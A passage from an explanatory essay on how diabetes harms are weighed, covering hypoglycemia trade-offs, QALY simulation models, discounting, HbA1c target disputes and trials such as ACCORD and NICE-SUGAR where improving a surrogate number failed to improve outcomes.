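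Suppose a diabetes trial has 100 people in each group and compares each person on the new insulin with each person on the old one, first on severe hypoglycemia and then, if they tie, on HbA1c. Three people on the new insulin and one on the old have a severe episode, roughly the proportions with serious events in ONWARDS 6. Of the 10,000 pairs, the new insulin loses 297 and wins 97 on severe hypoglycemia, and HbA1c decides the other 9,606. If the new insulin wins 55% of those, it wins about 5,380 pairs overall and loses 4,620, a ratio of 1.16. It comes out ahead despite three times as many severe episodes, because those episodes decide only 4% of the pairs. Ranking a harm first therefore does not guarantee that it has much influence on the result.

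### Automated pumps and the tighter range

In the DCCT, better glucose control came with three times as many severe lows. Automated insulin delivery, in which an algorithm sets a pump's dose from CGM readings, has changed that trade-off. The algorithm can cut insulin delivery when glucose is heading low at night and add a little when it is drifting up. Most of these systems are hybrid, meaning the wearer still has to tell the pump about meals.

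DCLP3, a six-month trial that also supplied some of the GRI's tracings, compared one of these systems with a sensor and pump that weren't fully automated. Average time in range rose from 61% to 71% with the automated system and stayed at 59% without it. Time below 70 was about 0.9 percentage points lower with the automated system. Any score that counts both harms as bad will favour a treatment that reduces both, so the exchange rate between them hardly matters in such cases.

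People face the same choice when they decide how to use the improvement. They can keep the same average glucose and have fewer lows, or aim lower and accept about as many lows as before. This choice is behind the dispute over time in tight range, the percentage of readings between 70 and 140 mg/dL. *Time in range*, a review of the CGM targets, already described 70 to 140 as an occasional secondary range, mainly for regulatory purposes and for comparing studies. Automated pumps have made it a realistic goal for more people.

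The following rough calculation assumes that the logarithms of a person's readings follow a bell curve. The 2019 panel's target for the coefficient of variation (CV) is 36% or less.

| Average glucose | CV | Below 70 | 70 to 140 | 70 to 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 154 | 36% | 1.9% | 44% | 71% |
| 130 | 36% | 5.5% | 60% | 81% |
| 130 | 28% | 1.7% | 64% | 89% |

Lowering average glucose from 154 to 130 mg/dL without making it steadier adds a lot of time in the tight range but pushes lows over their limit. If glucose also becomes steadier, time in the tight range rises slightly more and lows don't increase. The tight range is therefore a much safer goal for someone on a good automated insulin system than for someone on injections whose glucose still swings widely.

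Supporters of the tighter range can point to the DCCT, which found no HbA1c level below which the risk of complications stopped falling. They can also point to pregnancy, for which the 2019 panel set a range of 63 to 140 and still limited readings below it to less than 4%. But high glucose in pregnancy can harm the baby within months, which justifies an effort that might not be worth sustaining for decades. However, few studies have followed people long enough to show how extra time between 70 and 140 affects their eyes and kidneys. A goal that most people miss can also discourage them or push them into taking too much insulin.

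Recent guidance has mostly kept the wider range as the standard. A 2025 Japanese consensus statement, *Consensus statement on novel glucose-related metrics obtained through advanced medical devices*, defines time in range as time between 70 and 180. The July 2026 review by Williams and colleagues lists time in tight range among the established clinical measures, but describes it as a tool for specific populations. The evidence fits a compromise in which everyone keeps the limits on lows, and only people comfortably within those limits, most of whom use automated pumps, aim for the tighter range.

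## Adding up harms over a lifetime

Separate limits on low and high blood sugar don't show how many extra lows are worth accepting for a given amount of protection for the eyes and kidneys. Health economists compare these harms using a common unit, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). A year in perfect health counts as 1 QALY, death counts as 0, and a year in worse health falls in between. If a year of blindness has a quality weight of 0.69, a person loses 0.31 QALYs for each year of blindness, equivalent to about 113 days in perfect health.

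To score a diabetes treatment this way, an economist simulates patients' lives until they die. The economist multiplies each year by a quality weight, subtracts a little for every episode of low blood sugar, gives later years less weight, and adds up the results.

### One patient, one year at a time

The University of Oxford's UKPDS Outcomes Model is one of the most widely used simulators. Its data come from the UK Prospective Diabetes Study, which recruited 5,102 people with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes between 1977 and 1991 and followed them for up to 30 years. *UKPDS Outcomes Model 2* (Hayes, Leal and colleagues, 2013) gives equations, fitted to these data, for the yearly risk of death and of eight complications: heart attack, other heart disease caused by narrowed arteries, heart failure, stroke, amputation, blindness, kidney failure and foot ulcer.

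The program moves a simulated patient forward one year at a time. It calculates the probability of each complication from the patient's age, HbA1c, blood pressure, smoking, past complications and other factors, then draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the risk of stroke is 2% and the draw is 0.013, the patient has a stroke, which raises the risk of further complications. Another draw determines whether the patient dies. Survivors continue to the next year. The program simulates the whole life many times to average out chance. HbA1c did not independently predict death, so in this model a lower HbA1c lengthens life only by preventing complications that kill.

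Dakin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Using QALYs as an Outcome for Assessing Global Prediction Accuracy*, give the model's usual quality weights. A person with diabetes starts at 0.807, a stroke takes off 0.165 for good, and kidney failure takes off another 0.330. An invented patient might go through these four years:

| Year | Event | QALYs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.807 |
| 2 | Stroke | 0.642 |
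| 3 | Kidney failure | 0.312 |
| 4 | Death halfway through the year | 0.156 |

The total is 1.92 QALYs, against 3.23 for four years without complications. Subtracting a fixed amount for each complication is also a choice. If the two complications each remove a proportion of the remaining quality, year 3 scores 0.38 instead of 0.31. *Cost-utility analysis of empagliflozin compared with dapagliflozin* reports that the CORE model, another common simulator, uses only the lowest of several simultaneous weights, which would give year 3 a score of 0.48.

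Early death accounts for most of the QALYs lost. When Dakin and colleagues simulated the participants of EXSCEL, a large trial of the diabetes drug exenatide, the participants lost an average of 0.885 QALYs to early death and only 0.064 to reduced quality of life from complications. But the model predicts deaths poorly. Coleman, Adler and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the risk of cardiovascular outcomes and all‐cause mortality*, ran it on TECOS, a trial of the drug sitagliptin. It predicted that 15.4% of the sitagliptin group would die within three years, but 7.5% did. Heart attacks now kill fewer people than they did when the original study began, which probably explains part of the gap.

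Coleman and colleagues found that the model did reproduce the relative risks between treatment groups. This is a weak test, because neither drug had much effect on its trial's main outcome, so a model that predicted no effect from any drug would also have come close.

The Oxford model's eight complications don't include hypoglycemia, so anyone using the model has to subtract that harm separately. The CORE model takes the rates of severe and milder hypoglycemia as inputs. Many analyses count few side effects or none. Pesonen, Jylhä and Kankaanpää (2024), in *Adverse drug events in cost-effectiveness models of pharmacological interventions for diabetes*, reviewed 242 reports on treatments for diabetes and diabetic eye disease. They found that 26% of the analyses counted more than two side effects, 61% counted one or two, and 13% counted none.

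### How much quality of life a low costs

Many of the quality weights come from time trade-off surveys, in which respondents choose between a longer life with a health problem and a shorter one in full health. Someone who finds 27 healthy years exactly as good as 30 years with diabetes and a mild episode of low blood sugar every month gives that condition a weight of 27/30, or 0.9.

Evans, Khunti and colleagues (2013), in *Health-related quality of life associated with daytime and nocturnal hypoglycaemic events*, put such choices to 8,286 members of the public in five countries and to 2,154 people with diabetes. The public's answers gave these losses:

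| One episode | QALYs lost | Days of good health |
|---|---|---|
| Mild low, daytime | 0.004 | 1.5 |
| Mild low, night | 0.007 | 2.6 |
| Severe low, daytime | 0.057 | 21 |
| Severe low, night | 0.062 | 23 |

People with diabetes gave broadly similar answers. Novo Nordisk funded the study and employed one of its authors.

A single figure per episode leaves out how strongly the answers depended on frequency. Respondents gave a weight of 0.844 to diabetes without lows, 0.762 to diabetes with one severe daytime low a year, and 0.739 to diabetes with four. The first severe low lowered the weight by 0.082, and the next three lowered it by an average of less than 0.01 each. Evans and colleagues reduced the figure for severe lows to allow for worries that mild lows already cause. People may well get used to lows, but Evans and colleagues also suspect that some respondents paid more attention to the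 description of the condition than to the number of episodes.

This has a large effect on the value of a treatment for people with many lows. Prust, Lalama and colleagues (2026), in *Economic evaluation of insulin glargine compared with human insulin*, used data from a trial in young people with type 1 diabetes in Tanzania and Bangladesh. Sensors recorded night-time lows at a rate of 109 a year on the older insulin and 83 on glargine. At 0.007 QALYs each, 109 lows would cost 0.76 QALYs a year, which would put these young people's lives barely above death. Prust and colleagues instead used a curve that other researchers had fitted to the Evans data:

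QALYs lost per year = 0.0221 × n^0.3277

Here n is the number of night-time lows. The losses are 0.103 and 0.094, so glargine gains 0.009 QALYs a year, about a twentieth of the 0.18 that the flat rate would give. Each additional low reduces quality of life by less, but it may be more physically dangerous because repeated lows dull the warning symptoms. A simulation can include both effects because the chance of a severe episode and the resulting loss of quality of life are separate inputs.

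The weights for slow harm vary even more. *The effect of patients' risks and preferences on health gains* (Vijan, Sussman and colleagues, 2014) uses a yearly loss of 0.31 for blindness. The weights in *The long-term cost-effectiveness of oral semaglutide versus empagliflozin and dulaglutide in Portugal* imply a loss of 0.074 for severe vision loss. The Oxford model's default is zero, because blindness had no significant effect on quality-of-life scores in its source data. Using the Evans figure for a severe daytime low, a year of blindness or severe vision loss is as bad as about five severe lows under the first weight, about one under the second, and none under the third.

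### What a delay of 25 years does

Economists usually discount later health. At a yearly rate r, a harm t years away keeps this share of its weight:

1 / (1 + r)^t

The last column below shows how many severe lows this year would equal one year of blindness 25 years from now, using 0.057 for a severe low and 0.31 for blindness.

| Rate per year | Weight left after 10 years | After 25 years | After 40 years | Severe lows now per year of blindness in 25 years |
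|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5.4 |
| 1.5% | 86% | 69% | 55% | 3.7 |
| 3% | 74% | 48% | 31% | 2.6 |
| 3.5% | 71% | 42% | 25% | 2.3 |
| 5% | 61% | 30% | 14% | 1.6 |

Raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 3.5% makes the future blindness count for about 40% less, even though the medical facts stay the same. The choice of rate is also not fully settled. Two Chinese analyses that ran the Oxford model cite the World Health Organization for their rate, but *A health economic analysis of an integrated diabetes care program in China* uses 3% and *Cost-Utility Analysis of Once-Weekly Semaglutide, Dulaglutide, and Exenatide for Type 2 Diabetes* uses 5%. Learning algorithms use the same arithmetic, with a setting called the discount factor.

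The usual argument for discounting health is that costs are discounted too. If economists discounted only costs, delaying any programme would make it look better, because its cost would shrink while its benefit stayed the same. The argument against is that a year of sight at 60 is worth as much to the person living it as a year of sight at 35. The simulation already counts deaths, so the chance that the patient dies before the complication arrives is not a reason to discount.

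Time preference can also affect the quality weights. In a time trade-off, people say how many years they would give up from the end of life to avoid a health problem. Someone who cares little about distant years will give up more of them, which makes the problem look worse than it feels. Evans and colleagues did not correct for this, so using their weights in a model that also discounts future years counts time preference twice.

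### Age and the burden of treatment

Vijan and colleagues used a lifetime simulation to ask when lowering HbA1c in type 2 diabetes does more good than harm. They treated the daily burden of treatment (side effects, injections, the nuisance of pills) as a loss in quality of life that starts immediately and lasts as long as the treatment. The table shows QALYs gained per 100 years of treatment that lowers HbA1c from 8.5% to 7.5%. The rows give the burden in days of good health lost per year, and the columns the patient's age at diagnosis.

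| Yearly burden | Age 45 | Age 55 | Age 65 | Age 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 days | 3.47 | 2.65 | 1.78 | 1.04 |
| 3.7 days | 2.36 | 1.56 | 0.72 | 0.01 |
| 9 days | 0.52 | −0.26 | −1.05 | −1.69 |
| 18 days | −2.50 | −3.24 | −3.96 | −4.50 |

When treatment imposes almost no burden, everyone gains, with a lifetime benefit of 0.91 QALYs for a 45-year-old and 0.10 for a 75-year-old, who has less time left to develop complications. A burden equivalent to less than four days a year cancels the older person's gain, while the younger person still benefits with a burden of up to about eleven days.

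The drug therefore matters as much as the target. Starting metformin, a cheap tablet that rarely causes hypoglycemia, gained 1.2 QALYs at age 45 and 0.15 at 75. Adding insulin ten years after diagnosis lost QALYs at every age, including 0.5 for people diagnosed at 45. Vijan and colleagues estimated insulin's burden at 0.0372 QALYs a year, or 13.6 days. Injections accounted for 0.03 of that, weight gain for 0.007, and hypoglycemia for less than 0.0003, a little over two hours a year.

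The model's case against insulin thus depends almost entirely on how much people mind injecting, and very little on lows. The model assumes one severe low per 500 patients a year, so the result doesn't apply to type 1 diabetes, where lows are far more common and patients need insulin. Published estimates of insulin's burden range from 0.02 to 0.12. A reader who thinks 0.03 is too high for injections can replace it and see how the result changes.

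Several other assumptions favoured treatment. Vijan and colleagues did not discount future outcomes, although discounting would have shrunk the distant benefits more than the immediate burden. They also assumed that each one-point drop in HbA1c cuts the risk of coronary heart disease by 15%, which they call optimistic.

### The 2018 dispute over targets

In March 2018 the American College of Physicians advised doctors to aim for an HbA1c between 7% and 8% in most people with type 2 diabetes. It also advised them to consider cutting back treatment in patients below 6.5%, and to stop aiming for a specific HbA1c in patients with less than about ten years to live. The American Diabetes Association and other specialist groups publicly objected to this advice. The Association recommended below 7% for many adults, with looser goals for frail people and those prone to severe low blood sugar.

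The College based its argument on the large trials, in which aiming for 7% or lower had not reduced deaths, heart attacks or strokes over roughly five to ten years, compared with aiming for about 8%, and had caused more low blood sugar and weight gain. Most of the benefit to small blood vessels was in early signs of damage, such as protein in the urine. In ACCORD, an American trial that aimed for under 6%, 257 people died in the intensive group and 203 in the standard group, and the researchers stopped the intensive treatment early in 2008.

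The Association answered that five to ten years is too short to judge protection against blindness and kidney failure. It also argued that the College had given too little weight to newer drugs, which lower glucose with little risk of pushing it too low and in some cases protect the heart. It feared that a looser target for "most" patients would leave younger people undertreated.

The Vijan results suggest that the two sides disagreed largely because they had different patients in mind. Lowering HbA1c from 7.5% to 6.5% with an almost burden-free drug gained 2.85 QALYs per 100 years of treatment at age 45 and 0.83 at age 75. With a treatment burden of 3.7 days a year, the 75-year-old lost QALYs overall. A single target for "most people" therefore cannot suit both groups. The argument from newer drugs is also a clearer case for prescribing those drugs than for the 7% target, because a drug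 that protects the heart by some route other than glucose does so whatever the patient's HbA1c.

Patients may not agree with either side. Many older people surveyed disagreed with guidelines that relax treatment as life expectancy shortens (Johns Hopkins Medicine, *survey suggests elderly patients with diabetes may favor more aggressive blood sugar*, 2019).

### Where a yearly sum goes wrong

Adding up harm year by year works best when each year's harm depends on that year's conditions, but in diabetes harm often depends on conditions long before. When the DCCT ended, its doctors offered intensive treatment to everyone, and most participants joined a follow-up study called Epidemiology of Diabetes Interventions and Complications (EDIC). The two groups' HbA1c soon converged at around 8%. But retinopathy kept advancing more slowly in the former intensive group, and that group's risk of a cardiovascular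 event was 42% lower (95% confidence interval 9 to 63%) over an average of 17 years from the start of the trial. Researchers call this lasting effect metabolic memory.

The Oxford model uses the previous year's HbA1c, so two simulated people who match on that and every other input face the same risk, even if one spent the past decade at 7% and the other at 10%. A model like this probably undervalues good control early in life. A modeller could add HbA1c from earlier years as an input, though estimating its effect takes decades of data.

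A score that stopped after the first year of the DCCT would have favoured the worse treatment, because lowering glucose quickly can worsen retinopathy that a person already has. Within that year, retinopathy worsened in 13.1% of the intensive group and 7.6% of the conventional group. Most of the affected patients in the intensive group recovered by 18 months, and the group as a whole did far better in the long run.

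Fast and slow harm may also be linked. J-DOIT3, a Japanese trial, compared stricter and standard control of glucose, blood pressure and cholesterol in 2,540 people with type 2 diabetes over a median of 8.5 years. In *Effect of a Multifactorial Intervention on Retinopathy*, Sasako, Ueki and colleagues (2025) report that new retinopathy was 17% less likely with stricter treatment, while existing retinopathy progressed at the same rate in both groups.

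The more lows people had, the more often they developed new retinopathy. Compared with people who had no lows, the risk was 25% higher for those who had up to one every two years and 85% higher for those who had more than one a year. Most of these lows were mild. Lows were not clearly linked to existing retinopathy getting worse.

This is only an association. People who have frequent lows may have had more unstable glucose or needed stronger drugs, and either could be associated with eye damage. Sasako and colleagues suggest that high insulin levels during a low might harm blood vessels, but the trial did not test this. If lows do damage the retina, a model that counts only their immediate effect on quality of life underestimates their harm.

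### What a single weight hides

In principle, the weight of an hour at a given glucose level is a sum over all the harms it might cause:

weight = sum of (chance of the harm × quality lost × discount for delay)

The clinicians who ranked glucose tracings for the GRI made some version of this calculation in their heads, and the index records only the result. One clinician may think an hour at 50 mg/dL has a 2% chance of causing an episode that takes away 0.03 QALYs. Another may put the chance at 1% and the loss at 0.06. Both arrive at an expected loss of 0.0006 QALYs, so their rankings would look the same. If a better alarm halved the chance of an episode, an economist could change that one input, but the GRI's developers would have to survey clinicians again. The GRI also gives an hour at 250 mg/dL the same weight for a 25-year-old and an 85-year-old, although the older person has far less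 time to develop complications.

Disagreements between experts are hard to resolve for the same reason. In *Use of the Analytic Hierarchy Process for Medication Decision-Making*, a group of experts compared the goals of type 2 diabetes treatment in pairs and judged lowering HbA1c 1.8 times as important as avoiding serious harms. *Is There Any Difference in Preferences Between Patients and Physicians?* reports a choice experiment with 168 physicians in which removing all risk of hypoglycemia scored 0.98 and cutting HbA1c by 2.5 points scored 0.35. We can't tell from the weights whether the two groups disagreed about how likely hypoglycemia is, how bad it is or how much distant complications matter, or whether they were just asked different questions.

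Outsiders can challenge each step of a QALY model only if they can see the steps. *A Review of Economic Models Submitted to NICE's Technology Appraisal Programme* (Daly, Elvidge and colleagues, 2022) examined models that companies had sent to NICE, the body that advises England's health service on which treatments to fund. Independent reviewers called several of the models a "black box" because they could not reproduce the results. The reviewers also warned that QALYs may miss much of the fear of low blood sugar, which can affect a person's whole day even when no episode occurs.

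These models also cannot replace the GRI for routinely sorting a clinic's patients by two weeks of sensor readings, because they use yearly HbA1c and counts of episodes. To apply them to sensor data, someone would first have to measure how often an hour at 50 mg/dL leads to a severe episode, which the GRI's clinicians also had to guess.

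## What happened when the numbers became targets

HbA1c predicts who will develop eye and kidney damage, and the DCCT showed that lowering it prevents some of that damage. Doctors, regulators and insurers then began to treat a lower HbA1c as a goal in itself. Regulators approved drugs for lowering it, guidelines set a target level, and insurers graded doctors on how many of their patients reached it.

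Medical researchers call a laboratory proxy such as HbA1c a surrogate. A surrogate can predict an outcome well and still make a poor target, because a treatment may improve the laboratory value without improving the outcome, or cause a separate harm that the value doesn't reflect.

### Pushing HbA1c towards normal

In observational studies of type 2 diabetes, each extra percentage point of HbA1c was associated with an 18% higher risk of cardiovascular events and a 12 to 14% higher risk of death. The ACCORD trial (Action to Control Cardiovascular Risk in Diabetes) tested whether lowering HbA1c to a normal level would reduce those risks. *Effects of Intensive Glucose Lowering in Type 2 Diabetes* (Gerstein, Miller and colleagues, 2008) reports on the trial's 10,251 volunteers, who had an average age of 62 and either had cardiovascular disease or were at high risk of it. The 77 clinics randomly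 assigned half to aim for an HbA1c below 6.0% (the intensive group) and the rest to aim for 7.0 to 7.9% (the standard group). Doctors gave the intensive group more drugs of every class. Its median HbA1c fell from 8.1% to 6.7% within four months and settled at 6.4%, compared with 7.5% in the standard group.

If the observational figures had reflected cause and effect, a gap of 1.1 points should have cut deaths by 12 or 13%. Instead, the intensive group had more deaths, 257 against 203, or about one extra death for every 95 people treated for 3.5 years. The hazard ratio, which compares the two groups' death rates over time, was 1.22 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.46). The trial's sponsor ended the intensive treatment in February 2008, 17 months early, on the advice of an independent safety committee.

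The problem did not show in the trial's main outcome, which counted a person's first nonfatal heart attack, nonfatal stroke or cardiovascular death as one event. The intensive group had slightly fewer events (352 against 371), with fewer nonfatal heart attacks (3.6% against 4.6%) but more cardiovascular deaths (2.6% against 1.8%). The combined outcome gave a death the same weight as a heart attack that the patient survived, though few patients would consider them equally bad.

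Two other large trials ran at about the same time. *Intensive blood glucose control and vascular outcomes*, by Patel, MacMahon and colleagues, reports on ADVANCE, which aimed for an HbA1c of 6.5% or less. *Glucose control and vascular complications in veterans with type 2 diabetes* (2009) reports on VADT, a trial in US military veterans. The rates of severe lows in the table come from a review, *Cardiovascular disease and glycemic control in type 2 diabetes*. Each trial defined severe lows differently, so the rates are only roughly comparable.

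| | ACCORD | ADVANCE | VADT |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10,251 | 11,140 | 1,791 |
| HbA1c, intensive v standard | 6.4% v 7.5% | 6.5% v 7.3% | 6.9% v 8.4% |
| Typical follow-up | 3.5 years | 5 years | 5.6 years |
| People with severe lows, intensive v standard | 10.5% v 3.5% | 2.7% v 1.5% | 21.2% v 9.9% |
| Hazard ratio for death (95% interval) | 1.22 (1.01 to 1.46) | 0.93 (0.83 to 1.06) | 1.07 (0.81 to 1.42) |

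Weighting the three hazard ratios by their precision gives a combined figure of about 1.02, with an interval of 0.92 to 1.12. Together, the trials show no clear effect on deaths. But ADVANCE found 21% less kidney disease with intensive treatment, so lowering HbA1c still protected small blood vessels, which is consistent with the DCCT.

### Why more people died in ACCORD

Chance is one possible explanation. The interval only just excludes 1, and Gerstein and colleagues calculated that their 15 tests of secondary outcomes and subgroups had a 54% chance of producing at least one false positive. But the committee was monitoring deaths for safety from the start, and a doctor who saw such a result could not responsibly have continued the treatment.

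Low glucose was the obvious possible cause of the extra deaths, because lows that needed medical help were three times as common in the intensive group. Bonds, Miller and colleagues (2010) tested this with the trial's data in *The association between symptomatic, severe hypoglycaemia and mortality in type 2 diabetes*. In both groups, people who had had a severe low were more likely to die than people who had not (adjusted hazard ratio 1.41 in the intensive group and 2.30 in the standard group).

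Severe lows can account for only a few of the extra deaths. If they caused all of the added risk in the people who had them, they would explain about 15 of the 53 deaths that followed a severe low in the intensive group, and about 12 of the 21 in the standard group. The difference is 3 or 4 of the 57 extra deaths in the data Bonds and colleagues used. Reviewers who did not know which group a patient was in judged only one of the 451 deaths to be definitely related to low glucose.

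Some doctors still think low blood sugar caused the extra deaths in ACCORD. *Antidiabetic pharmacotherapy and anamnestic hypoglycemia in a large cohort* points out that ACCORD's investigators classed 19 of the 41 extra cardiovascular deaths as "unexpected or presumed" cardiovascular disease, and that some of these may have been unrecognised lows. This is plausible because participants tested their blood sugar with finger-pricks, which would have missed a fatal low during sleep. However, the share of people with severe lows was about twice as high in VADT's intensive group as in ACCORD's, and deaths in VADT did not clearly rise, although the trial was too small to rule out an increase.

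*Epidemiologic Relationships Between A1C and All-Cause Mortality* (Riddle, Ambrosius and colleagues, 2010) found that within the intensive group, the people with the lowest HbA1c were the least likely to die. Each extra percentage point of average HbA1c was associated with a 66% higher risk of death. Intensive treatment looked more dangerous than standard treatment only in people whose average stayed above 7%, so the extra deaths were concentrated among people who had missed the target.

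One explanation is that doctors kept adding drugs when a patient's HbA1c failed to fall. A rule of "treat until the number is reached" gives the most treatment to the people in whom it works least. The drugs might harm them through weight gain, interactions or unrecorded episodes of low blood sugar, while their HbA1c hardly improves. But Riddle and colleagues compared people by the HbA1c they reached, which the trial had not randomly assigned. People whose glucose resists treatment may be sicker to begin with, or may miss doses because they are ill.

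*Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality*, a reanalysis of ACCORD, reports that intensive treatment protected people once the researchers adjusted for treatment changes during the trial. Such adjustments work only if the data include whatever made doctors change the treatment, so the randomised comparison is more reliable.

The benefits of intensive treatment might also have needed more time to appear. *Intensive Glucose Control in Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* (Reaven, Emanuele and colleagues, 2019) followed VADT's veterans for up to 15 years. Cardiovascular events were 17% less common in the intensive group while the groups' HbA1c levels differed, but the advantage did not last once the levels converged. After 15 years, the hazard ratio for death was 1.02. In the DCCT, by contrast, the benefit outlasted the treatment by many years. Its volunteers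 were young when they joined, while the veterans were about 60 and had had diabetes for more than 11 years on average, and 40% had already had a cardiovascular event.

### A drug that improved the number

The US approved rosiglitazone, a tablet that makes the body respond better to insulin, in 1999 because it lowered HbA1c. In 2007 Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski pooled 42 trials and found that people taking it had 43% higher odds of a heart attack (95% confidence interval 3 to 98%). Most of the trials were short and designed to measure glucose, so the result depended on a small number of heart attacks.

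RECORD, a trial of 4,447 people that rosiglitazone's manufacturer paid for, found no difference in its main outcome of cardiovascular hospital admission or death, but heart failure was about twice as common on the drug. In 2010 the FDA restricted rosiglitazone and the European regulator suspended it. The FDA lifted its main restrictions in 2013, after independent researchers re-examined RECORD's data. Far more people took rosiglitazone in ACCORD's intensive group than in its standard group, but Gerstein and colleagues' early analyses did not find that the drug explained the deaths.

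Doctors had prescribed rosiglitazone for eight years without a trial large enough to show how it affected the heart. In 2008 Allison Goldfine, a diabetes specialist, proposed that companies run a cardiovascular trial before approval and a larger one afterwards, according to NATAP, a US group that reports on HIV treatment. In December 2008 the FDA adopted a similar two-stage rule for new type 2 diabetes drugs. Before approval, a company had to show that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for cardiovascular risk, relative to the comparison group, was below 1.8. If it was above 1.3, the company usually had to run another trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3.

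The FDA still accepted HbA1c as evidence that a drug worked, but companies now had to look for a harm that HbA1c could not detect. The trials also found a benefit that HbA1c missed. In 2015 a trial in people with cardiovascular disease found that empagliflozin, a tablet that makes the kidneys pass glucose into the urine, cut cardiovascular deaths by 38%, though HbA1c differed by only a few tenths of a point between the groups for most of the trial. In 2020 the FDA proposed dropping the fixed limits and asking instead for safety data from more patients, including older people and people with kidney disease.

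### Tight control in intensive care

Very ill patients often have high glucose even if they have never had diabetes, because stress hormones raise it. In 2001 Greet Van den Berghe and colleagues in Leuven, Belgium, reported that keeping glucose between 80 and 110 mg/dL cut deaths in a mostly surgical intensive care unit from 8.0% to 4.6%. Many professional organisations then recommended tight glucose control for intensive care patients. But in 2006 the same centre did not reproduce the survival benefit in its medical patients, according to Wiki Journal Club's *NICE-SUGAR*.

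NICE-SUGAR tested the policy in 42 hospitals, mainly in Australia and New Zealand. *Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients* (Finfer, Chittock and colleagues, 2009) reports that tight control lowered average glucose from 144 to 115 mg/dL and raised deaths within 90 days from 24.9% to 27.5%, or one extra death for every 38 patients. Cardiovascular causes accounted for 76 of the 78 extra deaths.

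A third large trial, TGC-fast, was published in 2023. Nurses in the trial followed a computer algorithm that recommended each insulin dose and the time of the next test.

| | Leuven, 2001 | NICE-SUGAR, 2009 | TGC-fast, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,548 | 6,104 | 9,230 |
| Tight target (mg/dL) | 80 to 110 | 81 to 108 | 80 to 110 |
| Comparison group got insulin above | 215 | 180 | 215 |
| Feeding | Mostly by vein at first | Mostly by gut | No early feeding by vein |
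| Readings of 40 or below, tight v comparison | 5.1% v 0.8% | 6.8% v 0.5% | 1.0% v 0.7% |
| Deaths, tight v comparison | 4.6% v 8.0% (in intensive care) | 27.5% v 24.9% (90 days) | 10.5% v 10.1% (90 days) |

How patients were fed may explain much of the early benefit. In Leuven, doctors gave patients large amounts of glucose by vein from the first day, which raises blood glucose, so insulin may have been partly correcting a harm that the feeding caused. In NICE-SUGAR, patients got most of their calories through the gut, and the comparison group's glucose was only moderately high, so patients had less to gain from tight control.

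Near-normal glucose probably didn't cause the extra deaths in NICE-SUGAR's tight group. TGC-fast's tight group had a median morning glucose of 107 mg/dL, lower than the average of 118 in NICE-SUGAR's, yet dangerous lows were only about a seventh as common and deaths did not clearly rise. The lows or the large insulin doses in NICE-SUGAR are more likely causes. But TGC-fast's patients were much less sick on average, so comparing the two trials can't settle the question.

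*Hypoglycemia and risk of death in critically ill patients*, a follow-up of NICE-SUGAR, found that deeper lows went with a higher risk of death. Finfer and colleagues cautioned that this does not prove that the lows caused the deaths. A good alternative explanation is that patients with failing livers or severe infections are prone to lows and also likely to die. They also noted that more patients in the tight-control group received steroids, and suggested that insulin itself might strain the heart and circulation.

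*A Patient-Level Meta-Analysis of Intensive Glucose Control in Critically Ill Adults* (Adigbli, Li and colleagues, 2024) pooled the records of about 14,000 patients from 20 trials. In hospital, 27.3% of patients died with tight glucose control and 26.8% without it. Severe low blood sugar was 3.4 times as common with tight control, and no subgroup benefited. Most intensive care units now start insulin when glucose stays above 180 mg/dL and aim for 140 to 180.

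### Report cards

The National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), a US non-profit, grades health plans with a set of measures called HEDIS. Plans compete on the grades, and some insurers pay doctors bonuses for good results. The older HbA1c measure counted patients above 9%, a level at which most doctors agree that treatment needs to change. In 2006 NCQA adopted a measure of the share of patients below 7%.

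A pass mark of this kind rewards the wrong effort, even when the mark is sensible. On the made-up curve from the introduction, each 10% cut in HbA1c removes 40% of the risk of a complication. If the risk is 10 in 100 at an HbA1c of 11%, bringing a group of patients from 11% down to 8.1% would prevent about 7.7 cases per 100 people but earn no credit on a 7% measure. Moving patients from 7.1% to 6.9% would prevent fewer than 0.2 cases per 100 and earn full credit. Patients just above the pass mark are also the easiest to bring below it with one more drug.

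After ACCORD, NCQA limited the 7% measure to people under 65 without heart disease, dementia or certain other serious conditions, and added an 8% measure for a wider group. It later dropped the 7% measure. NCQA now measures the shares of people aged 18 to 75 with HbA1c below 8% and above 9%, and since 2024 it has accepted an estimate from a continuous glucose monitor in place of a laboratory HbA1c.

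Britain's scheme that pays family doctors for quality lowered its strictest HbA1c target from 7.5% to 7% in 2009, a year after the ACCORD trial, and moved it back to 7.5% in 2011. Since 2019 it has set a looser target of 9% for patients with moderate or severe frailty. This keeps frail patients in the scheme, so doctors still have a reason to treat very high glucose in a frail 85-year-old but no reason to push for 7%.

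### Older people with very low HbA1c

Kasia Lipska of Yale University and colleagues looked for overtreatment among 1,288 people aged 65 or over with diabetes, using US health survey data from 2001 to 2010. About 62% had an HbA1c below 7%. The share was 63% among relatively healthy people and 56% among those in very poor health, who needed dialysis or had trouble with basic tasks such as dressing. So doctors hardly seemed to adjust treatment to how much a patient could still gain from it. Of those below 7%, 55% were taking insulin or a sulfonylurea, the drugs most likely to cause seriously low blood sugar.

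The HEDIS measure can't be the main cause, because it arrived in the middle of the survey period and the share below 7% barely changed over the decade. Older guidelines and medical habit probably mattered more. Habit also makes doctors slow to reduce treatment. Jeremy Sussman and colleagues studied patients aged 70 or over in the US veterans' health system who were taking drugs that could cause low blood sugar. Even when a patient's HbA1c was below 6%, doctors reduced treatment in only 27% of cases.

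Among older Americans on Medicare, the public insurance programme, hospital admissions for high glucose fell from 114 to 70 per 100,000 person-years between 1999 and 2011, while admissions for low glucose rose from 94 to 105, according to another study by Lipska and colleagues. Diabetes became more common over the same period, which contributed to the rise. Adjusted for this, admissions for low glucose fell by about 10% and admissions for high glucose by 55%.

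Admissions miss most of the slow harm from high glucose, just as HbA1c misses the fast harm, so these figures don't show that lows had become the bigger danger. An admission for high glucose is usually for an acute crisis such as ketoacidosis. The count leaves out people who lose their sight or need dialysis after 20 years of high glucose.

### Matching the repair to the fault

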